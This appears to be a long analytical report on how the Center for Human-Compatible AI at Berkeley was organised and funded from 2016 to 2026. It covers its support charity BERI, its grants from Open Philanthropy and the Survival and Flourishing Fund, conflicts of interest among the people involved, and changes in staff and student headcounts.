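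CHAI also began to hire its own researchers. Andrew Critch, who had helped launch both CHAI and BERI, became its first research scientist in March 2018 and now works there part-time. Cody Wild and Steven Wang were research engineers from 2018 to 2021. Jonathan Stray came as a visiting scholar in April 2021 and became a full-time senior scientist a year later. He studies recommender systems, the software that chooses which news or posts people see. In May 2022 CHAI hired Brian Judge, a political scientist, as a full-time policy fellow. Neither recommender systems nor policy was among CHAI's topics in 2016, so these appointments let it take up new subjects without waiting for a professor to change direction.

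### A federation or a single laboratory

Bringing together professors from several universities gave CHAI expertise in robotics, psychology, decision theory and game theory from its start in 2016, along with the reputations of eight established researchers. The universities already paid the professors' salaries, so CHAI could spend its grant on students and other extra costs, and the professors would still have had jobs if the money had run out. Hiring the same range of experts into one laboratory would have taken years, and the founding grant could not have paid eight senior salaries for long while also supporting students and staff.

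A professor can lend a centre their name without giving it much time. In his report on the year to May 2023, Russell credited CHAI's student researchers with 32 papers and listed publications by himself, graduates, affiliates, research fellows and students. Dragan is named as a co-author of four papers. None of the other six investigators from 2016 is named, although some entries shorten the author list. The six may well have published relevant work that CHAI didn't count as its own. But the report includes work by affiliates as far away as Brussels, so distance alone doesn't explain their absence.

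Russell's time was also limited. He gave hundreds of talks and interviews that year, and since 2022 he has directed another Berkeley centre, on ethics, science and the public. His absences probably matter more than those of a professor in Michigan, because he is the named adviser of so many of CHAI's students.

Research spread across several universities is also harder to direct. A laboratory head can ask a full-time researcher to drop one project and start another, but Russell has no such authority over a colleague at Cornell. He can offer money for a student or an invitation to a workshop, but the money is less persuasive when a funder will support a member directly. Open Philanthropy recommended $775,000 for Dragan's own laboratory and $2,587,634 over three years for computing in the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and CHAI affiliate. Such grants may be the best way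 to get the research done, since the person who wins the money also runs the project, but they give members less reason to organise their work around the centre.

A laboratory with its own scientists would solve some of these problems but have higher fixed costs. Its staff need salaries every month and, without faculty posts, depend on the next grant for them. Engineers like those who worked at CHAI from 2018 to 2021 can build software that several students need but that no single professor has much reason to pay for.

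CHAI's students and full-time researchers form a Berkeley group around Russell, while the professors elsewhere seem to contribute mainly expertise, reputation and contacts. This may be sensible, since it costs little, but a funder shouldn't assume that a proposal naming eight investigators has eight research groups working on it. A director who wants research from another campus could budget for at least one student there, with a second adviser at the host university, and agree the subaward before announcing the partnership.

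## Getting work done outside university rules: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Some of the work a research centre needs isn't any one professor's job, such as running a workshop, updating a website or writing software that several students will use. CHAI has relied on the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity outside the university, for much of this work.

Andrew Critch founded BERI early in 2017, about six months after CHAI opened. It helps researchers who are trying to reduce existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), Critch asked the fund for $50,000. The fund gave him all the money it had, $14,838, and other donors supplied the rest. The fund's manager thought that an organisation outside any university could help several research groups and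 act faster than a university. The manager had not checked closely whether anyone else would fund BERI, and relied partly on personal trust in Critch, writing, "I know Critch and believe he can make this happen."

### What Berkeley could not do quickly

Later in 2017 BERI asked Open Philanthropy for money to work with CHAI. In its proposal, BERI argued that large institutions find it hard to hire people for short or urgent jobs. It said a small charity could try several contractors on short projects, with little paperwork, before offering anyone a longer engagement.

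BERI had two examples, both from CHAI. One was CHAI's first workshop, in May 2017. Berkeley's staff could not help set it up because it was held at short notice and outside office hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, a university administrator who assisted Russell, wrote that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone hoped for a lasting arrangement, because a regular partner who already knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could cover the hours when the department's staff were off duty.

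The other example was CHAI's website, which Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained herself. BERI lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI tried to hire its own contractor through the university. Milli wrote that the developer usually finished a request on the day he received it, faster than she had, and needed "almost no oversight". She could spend the time she saved on her own field.

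These were small favours, and BERI collected both testimonials for a funding application, so they were unlikely to be critical. The website example is more informative, because BERI had someone working while CHAI was still trying to hire through Berkeley.

BERI also argued that some work helps a contractor's career more than an academic's. A centre may want someone to prepare its code for public release, or to reproduce another group's result so that its own students can build on it. Young academics get little credit for this because universities mostly reward written research, whereas a contractor who hopes to work in industry can point to a finished product. This is a reason for CHAI not to give such jobs to its students, but it favours BERI only if Berkeley cannot quickly hire someone else, such as an engineer for three months.

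Open Philanthropy accepted the case. Its grant notice, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, gave its "impression" that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support, but did not compare hiring times or costs. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, makes the claim easier to believe with examples including hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying contractors abroad, and buying from a supplier that the university does not support. Obstacles like these mostly waste researchers' time and frustrate them. From the start, BERI also aimed to improve morale by making researchers feel that somebody was going out of their way to help them.

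### How a request becomes a contract

In 2017, a researcher who wanted BERI's help first described a gap that BERI might fill. The executive director then consulted BERI's advisers and vetted the task. He considered how much good the help would do and how replaceable it was, which presumably meant whether the researcher could get it elsewhere. If the task passed, BERI tried a contractor on a small piece of work, typically for two months, before offering anything that needed much training. BERI hired and paid the contractor, so the researcher could just send over the tasks, as Milli did by email.

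BERI expected to try a few people for each role and budgeted for several trial periods in each. This protects a centre from a bad long-term hire, but it takes time. If two candidates fail and the third succeeds, six months have passed, a third of the period BERI's budget covered. The speed BERI offered probably suits one-off jobs better than posts that take months to learn.

BERI wanted to fill or keep six contract roles for CHAI, roughly in this order of priority:

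1. A machine learning engineer, to turn theoretical algorithms into working code, reproduce published results and help CHAI to release its software.
2. A generalist for special projects, such as researching design firms or ergonomic desks.
3. An event coordinator in the San Francisco Bay Area, for venues, registration and logistics.
4. A typesetter for LaTeX, the system that computer scientists commonly use to format papers.
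5. A developer in the programming language Python, to review code and fix conflicts between software packages.
6. An illustrator for papers and presentations.

BERI also hoped to hire engineers to work with CHAI on AI software for virtual assistants. CHAI expected to learn something from the project about controlling more advanced systems. This role was the closest to research, while most of the others would save researchers time.

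### The first budget

BERI's 18-month budget allotted $162,490 to its own core operations and $241,400, about 60% of the total, to contractors who would work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for the full $403,890 in July 2017. The core team was to be a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer. The money for contractors came to about $13,400 a month, far too little for six full-time people, so BERI presumably meant to use most of them only occasionally.

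For every dollar BERI budgeted for CHAI's contractors, it budgeted 67 cents for its core. That is slightly more than Berkeley's current full research overhead rate of 60.5%, and far more than the 10% that Open Philanthropy now allows a university. The comparison is rough because a new charity has to pay for payroll and legal compliance before it has many clients, and BERI's core staff were also supposed to serve other research groups eventually. BERI had offered to arrange another $245,810 of contract work, for CHAI or others, without asking for more core funding. If Open Philanthropy had paid for that too, the core's share of the budget would have fallen from 40% to 25%.

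BERI asked for 18 months of funding in advance because it could not easily recruit contractors without guaranteeing at least a year of work. It had only about $50,000 of its own, including pledges and a $5,000 loan. It also told Open Philanthropy that it would move money between the CHAI roles as needs changed. Open Philanthropy was paying for this flexibility, and approving each role separately would have removed much of it.

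### The later grants for CHAI

Open Philanthropy went on to recommend four more grants to BERI for its work with CHAI. The amounts below are commitments, not spending.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
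| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| Between February 2022 and May 2025 | $1,050,000 (at first $500,000) | Stipends, software and computing for interns over two years |
| **Total** | **$3,535,050** | |

The grant for engineers came in January 2019, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy allowed BERI to hire them temporarily or permanently, so BERI no longer supplied only part-timers and contractors for odd jobs. Ten months later, Open Philanthropy extended the arrangement to machine learning researchers, whom it funded for only one year. The rest of the grant supported CHAI for two years, but Open Philanthropy did not specify what that support would consist of.

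The largest grant was for a computing cluster, a group of linked machines shared by many people to run experiments. Open Philanthropy expected BERI to help set up the cluster, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. Owning machines can be cheaper than renting computing time if students use them heavily for years, but somebody has to maintain them, and they age quickly. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for sending this money through BERI instead of Berkeley, though faster purchasing is a plausible one. It is also unclear whether BERI or the university owns the equipment. A director who copied the arrangement would want a written agreement on ownership and on who pays for repairs after the grant runs out.

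Open Philanthropy first listed the intern grant at $500,000 over two years. It updated the amount to $1,050,000 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a copy of the funder's revised notice. The notice gives no reason for the increase. CHAI had many interns by then. In *Research update*, Rachum (2025) described working alongside 20 others in a university building that spring. If those 21 people were a whole year's intake and no other donor contributed, the grant would provide about $25,000 for each of them, including software and computing.

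The cluster and the interns account for about 62% of the total, so most of the money went to things very different from the workshop and website help BERI first provided. The total also includes $162,490 for BERI's own core costs in 2017. Subtracting that leaves at most $3,372,560 for CHAI. The exact amount is unclear because the later notices do not show how much BERI kept for its own staff.

Several other grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to BERI do not belong in the sum. Open Philanthropy mentioned CHAI when it recommended $150,000 in general support, but it intended the money to help BERI find new partners. A later $100,000 in general support was not for any one group. Another $59,400 was for the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's investigators, though it may have helped people who also belonged to CHAI.

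### Critch's two positions

Critch ran BERI in its early days and vetted requests from CHAI, its main client, when he was either already working at CHAI or soon would be. He gives 2017–2021 as his years of full-time work there, but according to another chronology he became its research scientist in March 2018. BERI's 2017 proposal describes its unnamed volunteer executive director, almost certainly Critch, as a full-time AI safety researcher who wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI.

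This arrangement had advantages. Critch knew what researchers needed and could tell a useful request from a trivial one without long explanations. He was a volunteer at BERI, so he had no salary there to protect. But he was well placed to favour CHAI over other groups that wanted BERI's help, and his own research might benefit from that help. Open Philanthropy had specifically chosen to fund CHAI's requests, which reduced the room for favouritism, and there is no public sign that he abused his position.

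The overlap went beyond CHAI once BERI began making its own grants. In December 2017 the technology investor Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. A month later BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making and which Critch had co-founded. It is unclear whether he took part in the decision. That same month, BERI set up a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, to increase oversight of its grants. Its bylaws now include a conflict-of-interest policy, according to BERI's *Transparency*.

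Sawyer Bernath took over running BERI in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, so its daily decisions were no longer made by its founder. Critch still lists himself as BERI's president, an unpaid role that takes him between an hour a month and an hour a week. Since the spring of 2022 he has worked at CHAI for about a day a week and spent most of his time running a company. A new centre that starts a support charity will often have to rely on somebody it already knows, as CHAI did, but it could still ask someone with no post at the centre to approve its requests.

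### What the arrangement costs

A centre that uses an outside charity supports two administrations. Berkeley takes its share of the money that goes through the university, and BERI needs its own managers and accountants. Researchers may not notice this because donors pay for BERI's services. *BERI seeking new collaborators* (sawyer, 2020; sawyer is Bernath's username), which invited new groups to apply, emphasised that the services are free to them. Researchers therefore have little reason to ask whether the university could do the job more cheaply, so BERI's vetting has to keep demand in check.

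Responsibility is also harder to trace. CHAI assigns tasks to Russell's assistant, J.P. Gonzales, but BERI employs and pays him. Suppose BERI also pays an intern who works in a university building under a Berkeley student. BERI asks anyone with a complaint of harassment by its employees or representatives to write to its executive director or an outside mediator, but a complaint about the student would presumably go to the university. The intern may not know which institution is responsible, and each could assume the other is handling the complaint.

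A funder faces a similar difficulty. If the computing cluster stood idle, Open Philanthropy could question BERI, which received the grant, or CHAI, whose members were supposed to use the machines. BERI publishes its tax filings, its annual reports for 2020 to 2023 and audited accounts for most years since 2017. These can show how much it spent, but they are not designed to show whether a particular engineer was useful to CHAI. In 2017 BERI planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, and the hours its contractors worked, and to share these records only with funders. Open Philanthropy could have used them to check its grants.

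BERI's small size was another weakness. According to BERI, it had only one full-time core staff member until 2023, so an illness or resignation could have held up work for many research groups at once.

BERI also did little to protect CHAI against losing its main funder, Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 Tallinn had given BERI more than $7 million and Open Philanthropy had given it more than $3.3 million, according to the EA Forum, so BERI could probably have survived without Open Philanthropy. BERI's work for CHAI depended more on Open Philanthropy, which had by then committed about $2.5 million to that work, up to three-quarters of everything it had given BERI. Open Philanthropy was also paying for CHAI's research at Berkeley. If Open Philanthropy had lost confidence in CHAI, the centre could have lost its students' funding and its engineers at about the same time.

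### What researchers thought of the help

BERI told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that it would treat the satisfaction of the researchers it helped as a useful sign of success, provided it had chosen the right researchers. It could hardly promise specific results, since its job was to respond to needs as they arose. But satisfaction is a weak measure of a free service and does not show whether the research improved.

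In January 2022 BERI surveyed the people it had helped and asked what would have happened to their projects without it. On average, respondents thought that 35% of the projects would not have happened at all, and that another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or taken more of the respondents' own time. That leaves about 11% that BERI helped in neither way. The average estimate for projects that became slower or harder because of BERI was 1%, because one respondent answered 20% and 22 others answered zero.

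The answers are better evidence for BERI's main claim, that it saves researchers time, than for the exact percentages. BERI sent the survey to 58 people and 28 replied. It mostly chose people it had helped recently, and those who had a poor experience may have been less likely to answer. Researchers also had to guess what they would have done without BERI. BERI calculated the averages as if each collaboration had the same number of projects, which it acknowledged was wrong. The survey covered 14 university collaborations, so the results for CHAI alone could be better or worse.

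The anonymous comments fit the problem BERI set out to solve. One person valued its help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and several others praised how quickly it replied. There were few complaints. One respondent found BERI's advice "generally 90% good" and sometimes wished they had followed their own intuition. Another had left an organisation BERI supported, lost access to its help and had to move their operations elsewhere. Losing that help could matter to interns and young researchers at a centre like CHAI, who often change institutions and may have a project that outlasts their post.

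### The collaboration in 2026

CHAI is now one of many groups BERI has worked with. By May 2020 BERI had provided over $1 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, and was inviting others to apply. In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, elizabethcooper and sawyer (2023) put the figure at over $6 million and added Stanford and MIT to the universities supported. At the start of 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff. In 2026 BERI claims more than 150 collaborations and over $33 million of programme spending since 2017. The $33 million probably covers more than help for universities, since BERI also manages money and staff for projects outside them.

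It is less clear how much BERI still does for CHAI. CHAI's website still lists Gonzales as a BERI employee, but the entry may be old. The intern grant suggests that the two organisations were working together in 2025. Its two years would last until the spring of 2027 if they began with the increase in May 2025, but may already be over if they began with the original award. Neither organisation has announced an end to the collaboration.

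A new centre for AI safety may not need to set up its own version of BERI, because it can apply to BERI itself, which has also helped individual professors. Founders in other fields may find nothing similar. One reader of the forum post about whether animal welfare and global poverty needed such a service replied that those causes seemed to have few university groups large enough to make big contracts.

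## Renewing the grant and finding other donors

In November 2019, a little over three years into CHAI's founding grant, Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 to UC Berkeley for the centre. CHAI planned to spend it over two years on research by graduate students and postdocs. The $100,000 a year was 9% of the founding grant's yearly average and would probably have covered one or two people.

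Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* gives the award date. In the same month BERI received $705,000 for its work with the centre, so 78% of the new money went to BERI instead of the university. Open Philanthropy did not explain the split, but BERI could hire machine learning researchers itself, whereas Berkeley had to employ its own students and postdocs.

The supplement ran until about November 2021, three months after the founding grant was due to end. It was far too small for CHAI to admit new doctoral students with any confidence that it could fund their later years, so CHAI needed the grant renewed.

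### The 2021 renewal and its two figures

In January 2021, about seven months before the founding grant's term ended, Open Philanthropy renewed the grant for five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. A decision in August would have come too late for that year's doctoral applicants, because American computer science departments make most of their offers between January and April.

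Open Philanthropy first listed the renewal at $11,355,246 and changed the figure to $11,955,246 in April 2024. Some secondary accounts still use the older amount. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, for example, puts Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI at over $17.1 million as of June 2022, which matches the total of the three grants to Berkeley with the renewal at the older amount. With the current amount, the total is over $17.7 million.

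Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the extra $600,000. It may have awarded CHAI more money and added it to the old entry instead of announcing a new grant. But the two figures differ by a single digit, a 3 that became a 9, so its staff may have corrected a typing error. The date of the update doesn't show which happened. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy also updated its entry for a $40,000 grant to BERI for a New York University professor's project, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*. Its staff may have been working through old entries that month, so any extra money could have reached CHAI earlier.

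Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its yearly support with the renewal. The renewal averages about $2.39 million a year at the current figure, which is 2.15 times the founding grant's $1.11 million, or 2.04 times at the older figure. The new average exceeded Russell's estimate for CHAI's first year but was only about a third of what he had thought the centre might eventually need.

### A shorter explanation for a larger grant

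Open Philanthropy published much less about the renewal than about the founding grant. In 2016 it explained why it wanted an academic centre, listed Russell's other grants, reported his budget estimates and estimated the odds of CHAI's success. In 2021 it used three sentences to give the grant's amount and term, identify it as a renewal, and state that the money would "enable CHAI to expand its research and student training".

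Of the information the funder left out, the most useful would have been whether CHAI had met the 2016 forecast for its spending and reputation. The forecast's two-year deadline had passed more than two years before the renewal, so the funder must have known the answer or been able to get it. The funder also did not publish what the founding grant had paid for, how it had arrived at the new amount, or how much CHAI was receiving from other donors.

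The decision was not necessarily careless. Daniel Dewey investigated the 2019 supplement and Nick Beckstead the renewal, so at least two members of Open Philanthropy's staff had examined CHAI by then. They may also have felt that a known grantee needed less public justification than a new one. But a funder knows most about a centre when it renews a grant, and outsiders deciding whether to copy the arrangement would have learned more from an explanation in 2021 than from the predictions of 2016.

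### The other donors

According to CHAI's *Donate*, the centre accepts small gifts online or by cheque to the UC Berkeley Foundation, which receives donations for the university. In *Spring Donations* (2021), CHAI thanked Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, for $2,330 and its online donors for $17,746. Together, these gifts came to less than 1% of the renewed grant's yearly average.

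Larger sums came through two funds whose managers and founders knew CHAI well. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also given BERI its first money. In the fund's *September 2020* (2020), Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, explained a $75,000 grant to CHAI for a research engineer. He was far more candid than Open Philanthropy would later be about its renewal grant, which was roughly 160 times larger.

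Habryka attributed a large part of CHAI's value to Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter* and was about to leave. He was also sceptical of safety research that tries to fit closely into mainstream machine learning. Several authors had told him that they cut their papers' most important points about AI safety to get through peer review. Some had added needlessly complicated simulations whose results anyone could have predicted. One of Open Philanthropy's main hopes for CHAI was that a centre at a leading university would make safety research a normal part of the field, but if Habryka was right, gaining some of that acceptance had weakened the research.

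He also doubted that more money would help Russell produce more research. It might even reduce his output, because running an organisation takes time.

Habryka supported the grant anyway. CHAI's students reported that earlier engineers had helped them do substantially better work, and he hoped the centre would find other people as good as Shah. He thought there was about a 20% chance that he would change his mind about the value of such grants, and said the other managers in favour had fewer doubts. Adam Gleave, a CHAI doctoral student who had recently become a manager of the fund, took no part in the decision.

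The fund gave CHAI another $48,000 for research engineers in the spring of 2021. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), Gleave described CHAI as the only academic laboratory with a "critical mass" of people working on technical AI safety. He was not a neutral judge, but he wrote this to explain a grant to a new laboratory at Cambridge, and he wanted many more such groups. A donor who agrees with him might reasonably give any further money to other groups instead of CHAI.

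The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has been a much larger source. It mostly organises applications for wealthy donors, chiefly the investor Jaan Tallinn, who make the gifts. *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes how the amounts are set. Assessors estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and revise their estimates as they discuss them. The donors decide how far to trust each assessor. A spreadsheet combines these judgements into proposed grants, which the donors can adjust. The method favours applicants that at least one assessor is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, though any assessor can veto the group's endorsement of a grant.

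SFF lists Tallinn's gift to CHAI in that round as $779,000, but CHAI (2020) announced $799,000. One figure may be a misprint, or Tallinn may have paid slightly more than SFF had listed. SFF lists a further $247,000 for BERI as general support, whereas CHAI announced it as money for BERI's work with the centre. Habryka was one of the six assessors, so two apparently separate sources of money relied partly on the same person's judgement within a few months.

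The table lists the identified private support since the launch, excluding Open Philanthropy's. It uses SFF's amount for the 2020 gift and CHAI's description of the $247,000. The SFF amounts are recommendations, so the payments may have differed slightly.

| Period | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $75,000 | Research engineer |
| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $779,000 | General support of CHAI |
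| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $247,000 | BERI's work with CHAI |
| Early 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $898,000 | Andrew Critch's work at CHAI |
| Spring 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $48,000 | Research engineers |
| Spring 2021 | Founders Pledge and online donors | $20,076 | Donations to CHAI |
| Late 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $248,000 | BERI's work with CHAI |
| Late 2021 | Jed McCaleb, through SFF | $250,000 | BERI's work with CHAI |
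| Late 2022 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $168,000 | BERI's work with CHAI |
| Early 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $631,000 | BERI's work with CHAI |
| **Total** | | **$3,364,076** | |

Tallinn gave about $2.97 million of this, or 88%. McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave most of the rest. CHAI had added several names to its list of supporters but only one other large donor.

The largest single award went to Critch, who had also set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design its method for choosing grants. SFF says that a regularly changing group of independent assessors makes its recommendations. I found no public evidence that Critch influenced this one, nor any public account of how SFF handled his dual role. A director who accepts money from a fund that a colleague helped create would do well to explain at the time how the overlap was handled.

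The EA Forum's total for SFF, "nearly $780,000" by June 2022, covers only the 2020 gift to CHAI. By then SFF had also recommended the award for Critch and $745,000 for BERI's work with the centre. The forum's figure of over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, matches the two engineering grants in the table.

The amounts given by several other supporters are mostly unknown. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS as sponsors alongside Open Philanthropy. The known FLI and Leverhulme grants funded Russell's research before the center launched. CITRIS is a research institute within the University of California, so its support is internal, and CHAI has not said how much it was worth. Government agencies have also funded some of CHAI's work, but no public total exists.

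Grants to other parts of Berkeley are easy to mistake for CHAI's. The Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023) lists a $600,000 award to the university's AI Policy Hub, which trains graduate students in policy research and is run by other Berkeley centres. Open Philanthropy has also recommended grants to the university for studies of air pollution, cash transfers and tuberculosis.

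### Money for professors' own laboratories

Some donors have supported CHAI's professors without giving the money to CHAI. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $775,000 for Anca Dragan's group, the InterACT Laboratory. Open Philanthropy called the payment a "gift" in its notice, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. It did not use that word in its notices for CHAI, though the word alone does not determine how Berkeley books the money.

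Jacob Steinhardt, the CHAI affiliate, received an earlier award for his students in 2019. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* gives the amount as $1,111,000 over three years. The students were to study robustness, how machines can learn people's values, and how to combine the preferences of many people. The last two topics had been on CHAI's agenda since 2016. Also in 2019, CHAI itself received only $200,000 for students and postdocs.

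Open Philanthropy later gave $2,587,634 for computing in Steinhardt's laboratory, bringing its direct support for the two professors' groups to $4,473,634, equal to well over a third of the 2021 renewal. Other donors have also supported individual professors directly. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give Berkeley $365,000 for Emma Pierson, who is now on CHAI's faculty list.

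Such grants do little to meet a centre's shared needs. A grant to Dragan's laboratory may pay for a student who attends CHAI's seminars, but it does not pay CHAI's assistant director or fund a place for a student whose adviser has no grant. CHAI's director can't count on money in another professor's account when he draws up a budget, even if everyone involved regards the research as part of CHAI's mission.

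### Open Philanthropy's share

Open Philanthropy made three grants to Berkeley for CHAI, totalling $17,710,796: $5,555,550 in 2016, $200,000 in 2019 and $11,955,246 in 2021. It also made five grants to BERI for work with CHAI, worth $3,535,050, which brings the total to $21,245,846. These figures are the amounts committed, not the amounts spent.

Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's private support depends on which gifts are counted. The narrowest reasonable count excludes BERI and the award for Critch, which paid for one researcher. The widest adds the roughly $1.84 million that Russell already had from FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, because CHAI names both as sponsors. No count includes grants to professors' own laboratories or the $17,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for publicising Russell's book, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*.

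| Support included | From Open Philanthropy | From all identified private donors | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts for CHAI, without BERI or the Critch award | $17,710,796 | $18,632,872 | 95% |
| The same, with the Critch award | $17,710,796 | $19,530,872 | 91% |
| The same, with grants to BERI for CHAI | $21,245,846 | $24,609,922 | 86% |
| The same, with Russell's FLI and Leverhulme grants | $21,245,846 | about $26,450,000 | 80% |

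The 86% figure is probably the most useful, because it includes the work BERI did for CHAI and excludes money Russell had won before the centre existed. By that count, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn together gave over 98% of the identified private support. All the other donors combined gave less than $400,000.

Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's whole budget must be lower than 86%. Berkeley pays Russell's professorial salary and provides the building. Students may support themselves with fellowships or by teaching. CHAI has also used government money, and it has probably received private gifts that it never announced. If government agencies and the university had together contributed $500,000 a year over ten years, for example, the total would rise by $5 million and Open Philanthropy's share would fall to 72%.

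The missing amounts could be much larger than that, particularly if the budget includes professors' salaries. Calculating the real share for any year would require CHAI's accounts with spending listed by source, which Berkeley has not published.

### After January 2026

The five-year renewal ended in January 2026 if its term began with the award, or around August 2026 if Berkeley started the term only when the founding grant ran out. Neither CHAI nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has publicly announced another renewal.

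The lack of a published new award is poor evidence that the funding stopped. Coefficient Giving's current terms allow it to let a university keep unspent money after a grant ends. It may also have agreed to a new award that it has not yet published. The amount listed for the 2021 grant changed without explanation, and if that change was new money, Coefficient Giving can add funding by revising an old entry instead of publishing a new one.

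CHAI was still active in June 2026, several months after the earlier of the two possible end dates. It held its annual workshop at Asilomar that month and planned to invite about 250 people, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). But the workshop could have had its own sponsors or used money left over from earlier grants, so it does not show who was paying for students and staff.

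The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not seem to have filled any gap in CHAI's funding. It has listed no award for CHAI by name, or for BERI's work with it, since early 2023. Its 2026 round included two other Berkeley projects, one on healthcare AI and a workshop on AI and public feedback. The fund also recommended $549,000 in general support for BERI, some of which could reach CHAI. CHAI may not have applied for its own funding.

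In that round, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also joined Tallinn as one of SFF's donors. If CHAI applies to SFF again, it may be indirectly asking its main backer for money.

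## Judging what the money did to CHAI's size

When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in 2021, it roughly doubled the yearly amount, partly so that CHAI could train more students. CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students in 2020, a few months before the renewal, but its published list of people included 20 in September 2026. Over the same years it gained many more interns and its affiliates rose from 18 to 30, so whether CHAI grew depends heavily on which groups one counts.

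### Whom to count

The people who matter most to a funder are those whose time the centre pays for, but CHAI's public headcounts cover a much wider group. The 30 affiliates it listed in September 2026 include a research scientist at Google DeepMind, a professor in Brussels and a lawyer who has served on California's Supreme Court. Affiliates may offer advice, contacts or an occasional joint paper, but they have other employers, and adding one costs CHAI almost nothing.

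Students are harder to classify because a doctoral student at Berkeley may live on a fellowship, a teaching post or an adviser's other grants. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, says that CHAI was "funding and training 25-30 PhD students" in 2020–21. The founding grant could not have paid for that many in full. After overhead at the funder's current 10% limit, it averaged about $1.01 million a year, or about $40,000 each for the pay and tuition of 25 students, with nothing left for postdocs or staff. CHAI had some other donors by then and may have saved money from its early years, but at least some of its students must have had other support.

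A few certainly did. Russell (2022) reports in *CHAI Progress Report* that one of CHAI's students won a Hertz Foundation fellowship. Two others on the 2026 list have fellowships from a US defence programme and from a fund for research on cooperative AI. They may be as involved in the centre as anyone else, but a funder can't count them as a result of its grant.

Five of the former doctoral students on CHAI's alumni list began their degrees between 2012 and 2015, so the founding grant did not bring them to Berkeley either. The centre may still have changed what they worked on. Rohin Shah started in 2014 on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that AI safety mattered. A headcount doesn't distinguish students like him from those who would have done the same research without the centre.

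### Headcounts from 2016 to 2026

The table combines three snapshots with the arrivals that CHAI reported between them. A dash means that CHAI gave no figure.

| Group | August 2016 | Autumn 2020 | Added July 2020–Dec 2021 | Added May 2022–April 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty investigators, with Russell | 8 | 9 | – | – | 10 |
| Affiliates | – | 18 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Graduate students | – | roughly 25 | 8 | 2 | 21 |
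| Postdocs and research fellows | – | about 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Other researchers | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Central staff | – | 5 | – | – | 3 |

The 2020 figures come from a progress report that CHAI (2020) announced on October 20. CHAI counted "around 30 additional graduate and postdoctoral researchers", roughly 25 of them doctoral students. The rest were presumably postdocs and master's students. The centre's leaders gave Founders Pledge the same numbers.

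Russell repeated the headcount unchanged in April 2022. He also repeated a sentence describing the document as an account of CHAI's "first four years", although the centre was more than five and a half years old. Later in the same report he listed eight new affiliates, eight new graduate students and a new postdoc. The April 2022 headcount is therefore from 2020, and anyone who plots it as a separate point will wrongly conclude that CHAI had stayed the same size.

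The 2026 list has the opposite problem, because CHAI is slow to remove people. One research fellow's entry describes a post at the University of California, San Diego, and one researcher's describes her work at CHAI in the past tense. The doctoral students' starting dates give a better idea of what happened:

| Autumn of entry | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
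| Doctoral students listed | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The seven students who entered in 2019 or 2020 would be starting at least their seventh year, so several have probably finished. If all seven have, CHAI has 13 doctoral students, about half as many as in 2020.

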